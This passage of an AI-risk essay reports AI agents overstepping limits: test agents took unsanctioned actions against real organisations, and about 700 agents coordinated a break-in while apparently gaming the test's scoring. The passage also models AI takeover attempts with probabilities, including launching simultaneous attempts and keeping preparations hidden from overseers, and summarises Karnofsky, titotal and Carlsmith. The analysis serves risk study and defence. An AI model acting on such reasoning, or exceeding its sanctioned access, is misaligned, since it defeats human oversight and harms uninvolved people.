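An average of 5% can also describe an agent whose attempts are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent lacks something the task requires, in which case every attempt fails. If it has what it needs, each attempt has a 10% chance. A single attempt still succeeds 5% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is now

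0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 50%

More attempts can't raise this figure, because an agent that lacks the necessary ability or information will fail every time. The entrepreneur in the nanotechnology dispute thought this was true of building molecular machines without new experiments. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks followed much the same pattern, so retrying would often have been useless.

### When someone notices a failure

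A failed attempt can also end the whole effort. Suppose each failure has a 20% chance of alerting someone who stops the agent for good. An attempt then has a 5% chance of success, a 19% chance of ending in capture (0.95 × 0.2) and a 76% chance of failing unnoticed, after which the agent tries again. Its chance of ever succeeding is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19) ≈ 21%

Nearly all of that comes from the first ten attempts, so an agent with time for a thousand does hardly better than one with time for ten.

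| Assumptions | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 5% each | 92% |
| Independent attempts, 2.5% each | 72% |
| Incapable half the time, otherwise 10% each | 50% |
| 5% each, and each failure has a 20% chance of ending the effort | 21% |
| Incapable half the time, otherwise 10% each, with the same 20% chance | 18% |

Making the task twice as hard lowers the chance of success from 92% to 72%. If one failure in five stops the agent for good, the chance falls to 21%, even though the task is no harder than before. But stopping the agent for good is difficult, because someone has to notice the failure, work out who was responsible and be able to shut down every copy of the agent. If only 2% of failures lead to all of that, the chance of success is about 70%.

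### Many attempts at once

An agent could avoid this problem by making its takeover attempts simultaneously, as MIRI describes. If it launches all 50 together, catching one won't stop the others in time, and the chance that at least one succeeds returns to 92%, provided the attempts are independent.

The agent has to prepare the attempts first, though, and the risk of discovery grows with each one it prepares. If each preparation has a 5% chance of discovery, there is a 92% chance that someone discovers at least one of the 50. If a single discovery exposes the whole plan, the agent does best to prepare only 13 or 14 attempts, and even then it has only about a 25% chance of staying hidden and then succeeding.

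A more capable agent, with a 20% chance of success per attempt and a 1% chance of being discovered while preparing each one, could prepare 14 attempts and have an 83% chance of success overall. Each attempt would still be hard, since four out of five would fail, but hiding each preparation would be nearly trivial, since it would work 99% of the time. MIRI's argument therefore doesn't require any particular route to takeover to be trivial for the AI, but it does seem to require hiding to be nearly trivial. How easy hiding would be depends on the overseers as well as the AI.

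### Many agents of human ability

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He considers AIs that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and says they could win through numbers and resources if they coordinated against us.

Karnofsky points out that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and rent more computers,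 so their number might soon reach billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way to protect themselves from shutdown, for example by recruiting human allies who own property. He admits that his scenarios are speculative. He also assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and he leaves the reasons why to other posts.

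Defeating humanity would not be trivial for any single AI in this scenario, and probably not for all of them together, since they would need time, money and a safe base. The 300 million AIs are copies of one program, so they are likely to misjudge the same plan in the same way. If one fails because of a blind spot, the others probably will too. Large numbers therefore help more with dividing up the work of a single attempt, as people did on the Manhattan Project, than with making many separate attempts. This fits Karnofsky's description of the AIs as mostly behaving well while they wait for a chance to act together.

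That is also why he doubts that warning signs would save us. He guesses that we would see some, but he says that in civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. In his scenario, AIs cause trouble in scattered incidents, and the world keeps using AI anyway. In the terms of the earlier calculation, people often notice a failure but don't end the effort.

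### Failures as warnings

titotal, the physicist who doubted that AI would speed up nanotechnology as much as people expect, thinks early failures would make a great difference. In *The bullseye framework* (2023), titotal sorts future AIs by whether they want to take over the world and whether they could. An AI that wants to but can't is in the "warning shot" group. If it attacks, it loses. People then watch other AIs more closely and put more effort into making them safe, so the next AI is less likely to be hostile and less likely to win.

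titotal gives several reasons for expecting most AIs to be too weak to take over. All people have mental flaws and all complex software has bugs, so an AI will probably have some too, especially at things it wasn't built for. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracies, which did no harm to his chess. Developers will remove the flaws that affect an AI's job, but its job won't include conquering the planet. titotal also expects any plan for conquest to need experiments, which take time and might give the AI away.

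An AI could wait until it was stronger, but titotal thinks waiting is also risky because another AI with different goals might overtake it. Some AIs would therefore rebel before they were ready.

In one of titotal's stories, each new AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over, so almost all AIs are hostile but too weak to win. If even a small fraction rebel openly, the whole world is on its guard. After some rounds of regulation and research, half of new AIs are friendly, and these help guard against the others. titotal doesn't claim that this exact story is likely, only that it is much more likely than an accidental apocalypse.

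The numbers are invented, and the result depends on what counts as one AI. If developers build a thousand different AIs, the chance that at least one could take over is about one in a million. If each of Karnofsky's 300 million copies counts as a separate AI, the chance is about 26%. Copies presumably share their abilities, so it seems better not to count them separately. But Karnofsky worries about what the copies could do together, while titotal's odds are for AIs acting alone.

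A commenter on the post objected that titotal's conclusion depends on AIs being smart enough to want things and plan for them, but too dumb to realise that they would fail. The commenter thought this range of ability was probably extremely narrow and might not exist, because language models have already learned how such stories go. They also doubted that a need for experiments would make much difference, because adding a few months to a takeover would help only if people were watching, and the monitoring that titotal relies on did not exist. They added that an AI doesn't have to be flawless, only better than us in certain respects.

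Another commenter imagined an AI so much stronger than people that it might win even after they had learned from 99 earlier AIs that attacked too soon. In reply to a similar argument, titotal said that the smarter side wins only if it gets to compete for long enough. A gorilla would beat Einstein in a cage fight, for example, and humans begin with control of the planet's resources.

How people would respond to a failed attempt is a separate question. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) discusses the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI called Sable gets past one obstacle after another. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that already has AIs as capable as Sable. He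 also points out that people could make each obstacle harder to get past, for example with tighter security at AI companies or with cheap language models that watch other AIs for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks. Kraus says that assessing such a sweeping claim would take a book of its own.

### Why ease still matters

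The calculations so far treat the number of attempts as given, but an agent that plans also decides whether to try at all. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that this decision depends heavily on how easy success would be.

Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Success would mean living on the run under another name, and failure might mean prison. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how happy she is in her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

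We can put part of this into a formula if we leave out her scruples. Let s be the value to an agent of succeeding, f the value of trying and failing, and v the value of carrying on as it is. If the agent maximises expected value, it should try only if its chance of success is greater than

(v − f) / (s − f)

In an example of Bostrom's, an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith says in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that this plan would look less appealing if it carried even a 1% risk that someone would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that it has made the paperclip, could become 99.9% sure by taking over, and would lose the paperclip if the takeover failed. This table gives the result in its first row, followed by two other invented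 cases.

| The AI's situation | Carry on (v) | Succeed (s) | Fail (f) | Worth trying if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants one paperclip | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Wants as many resources as it can get | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Wants the same, but faces replacement next month | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The first AI would attempt takeover only if it were close to trivial for that AI. The second would try at 50-to-1 odds against success, and the third would try at any odds.

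Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting AI takeover depends on assuming that a superintelligence could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and if it had scruples about lying or killing, it could probably find a way to take over without doing either. Even a slight preference for ruling the world would then be enough to make it try. If success is uncertain or only a few routes are open, he says, we have to ask in detail what the AI stands to gain and lose. Whether takeover is trivial therefore matters to Carlsmith because it affects what an AI would choose to do, as well as what it could do.

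Readers of the 2024 post disagreed about v, the value of carrying on. One thought an AI would value the peaceful alternatives at close to zero because its goals would have almost nothing in common with ours. It would then lose little by attempting a takeover, so even a difficult one might be worth trying. Another thought peaceful alternatives would be worth a lot, because an AI could sell its labour, grow rich lawfully and buy a huge number of paperclips, whereas wars are wasteful and other AIs would resist. This reader argued that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth the trouble. Nobody can settle this yet, because v depends on the goals of an AI that doesn't exist. Carlsmith suggests that developers could try to raise v by making the AI's ordinary situation more satisfying to it, and that there may also be moral reasons to do this.

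The table also weakens the objection that titotal's warning shots require a foolish AI. An AI that expects to fail may still be right, by its own standards, to try. Titotal's impatient AIs are like the one in the third row because they expect a rival to overtake them. If many AIs are in that position, we should expect early failures. But if most have a lot to lose, they will wait, and people may see few attempts until an AI has a good chance of winning.

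Making takeover harder therefore reduces the risk in two ways for an AI that has something to lose. Each attempt is less likely to work, and the AI won't try if its chance of success is too low. For an AI with nothing to lose, only the first applies. This assumes, as Carlsmith does, that the AI weighs its options rationally and judges its chances fairly well. An overconfident AI would try when it shouldn't and fail more often.

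### What AI agents did in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges that each test one skill.

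AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, these rates are very uncertain. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from 3 to 6 could be partly luck.

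A company whose network resembled the simulation would not be safe just because the attack usually fails. At a 30% success rate, three independent attempts have about a 66% chance of at least one success, and ten have a 97% chance. An attack that fails after 22 steps may also have done damage already. But these probabilities leave out the effect of getting caught, which made the biggest difference in the earlier calculation. AISI is building harder tests that include active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

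In July 2026, AISI's own tests produced failures outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models worked on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

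The most serious attempts failed. Some of the actions had limited effects, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In one case, a person reviewing an agent's work refused to approve it. AISI says several attempts came close to succeeding, and that their failure depended on people being vigilant rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

These agents were unreliable and still created a risk for people who had nothing to do with the test. The figure of 10 in 122 measures how often an agent did something it shouldn't have. To estimate the expected harm, we would also need to know how often such actions work. Even if all 19 actions had been serious, independent attempts and every one had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 15%. But the actions were not independent, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what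 an earlier one had left behind.

AISI's response fits titotal's view of failures as warnings. The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security monitoring raised an alert, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It has since begun to tighten its controls on internet access and to introduce monitoring during tests. But AISI ran the agents itself and could switch them off. Stopping them would have been much harder if they had been running on computers it didn't control.

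The incident is weaker evidence about whether AIs would choose to rebel. AISI says the agents were trying to complete the task it had set them. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Carlsmith's formula applies to an AI that knows what it is risking, and these agents may not have known.

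Earlier the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AIs can coordinate. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, so the attack does not show that they would coordinate to overthrow anyone.

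People noticed this attack only after it had worked. It took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The week's delay did not matter much here, but it would matter if the first success were enough to cause serious harm.

We can't infer the chance of a much larger catastrophe from these cases. A takeover would involve many more obstacles than a break-in at one company, and far more people would try to stop it. Sceptics mentioned in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is evidence that causing one was not trivial for anyone who used the model with the filters and defences of the time. It is weaker evidence that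 the risk is small, because nobody knows how many people tried. If 1,000 people had made serious, independent attempts and all had failed, the chance of success could still be as high as 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.
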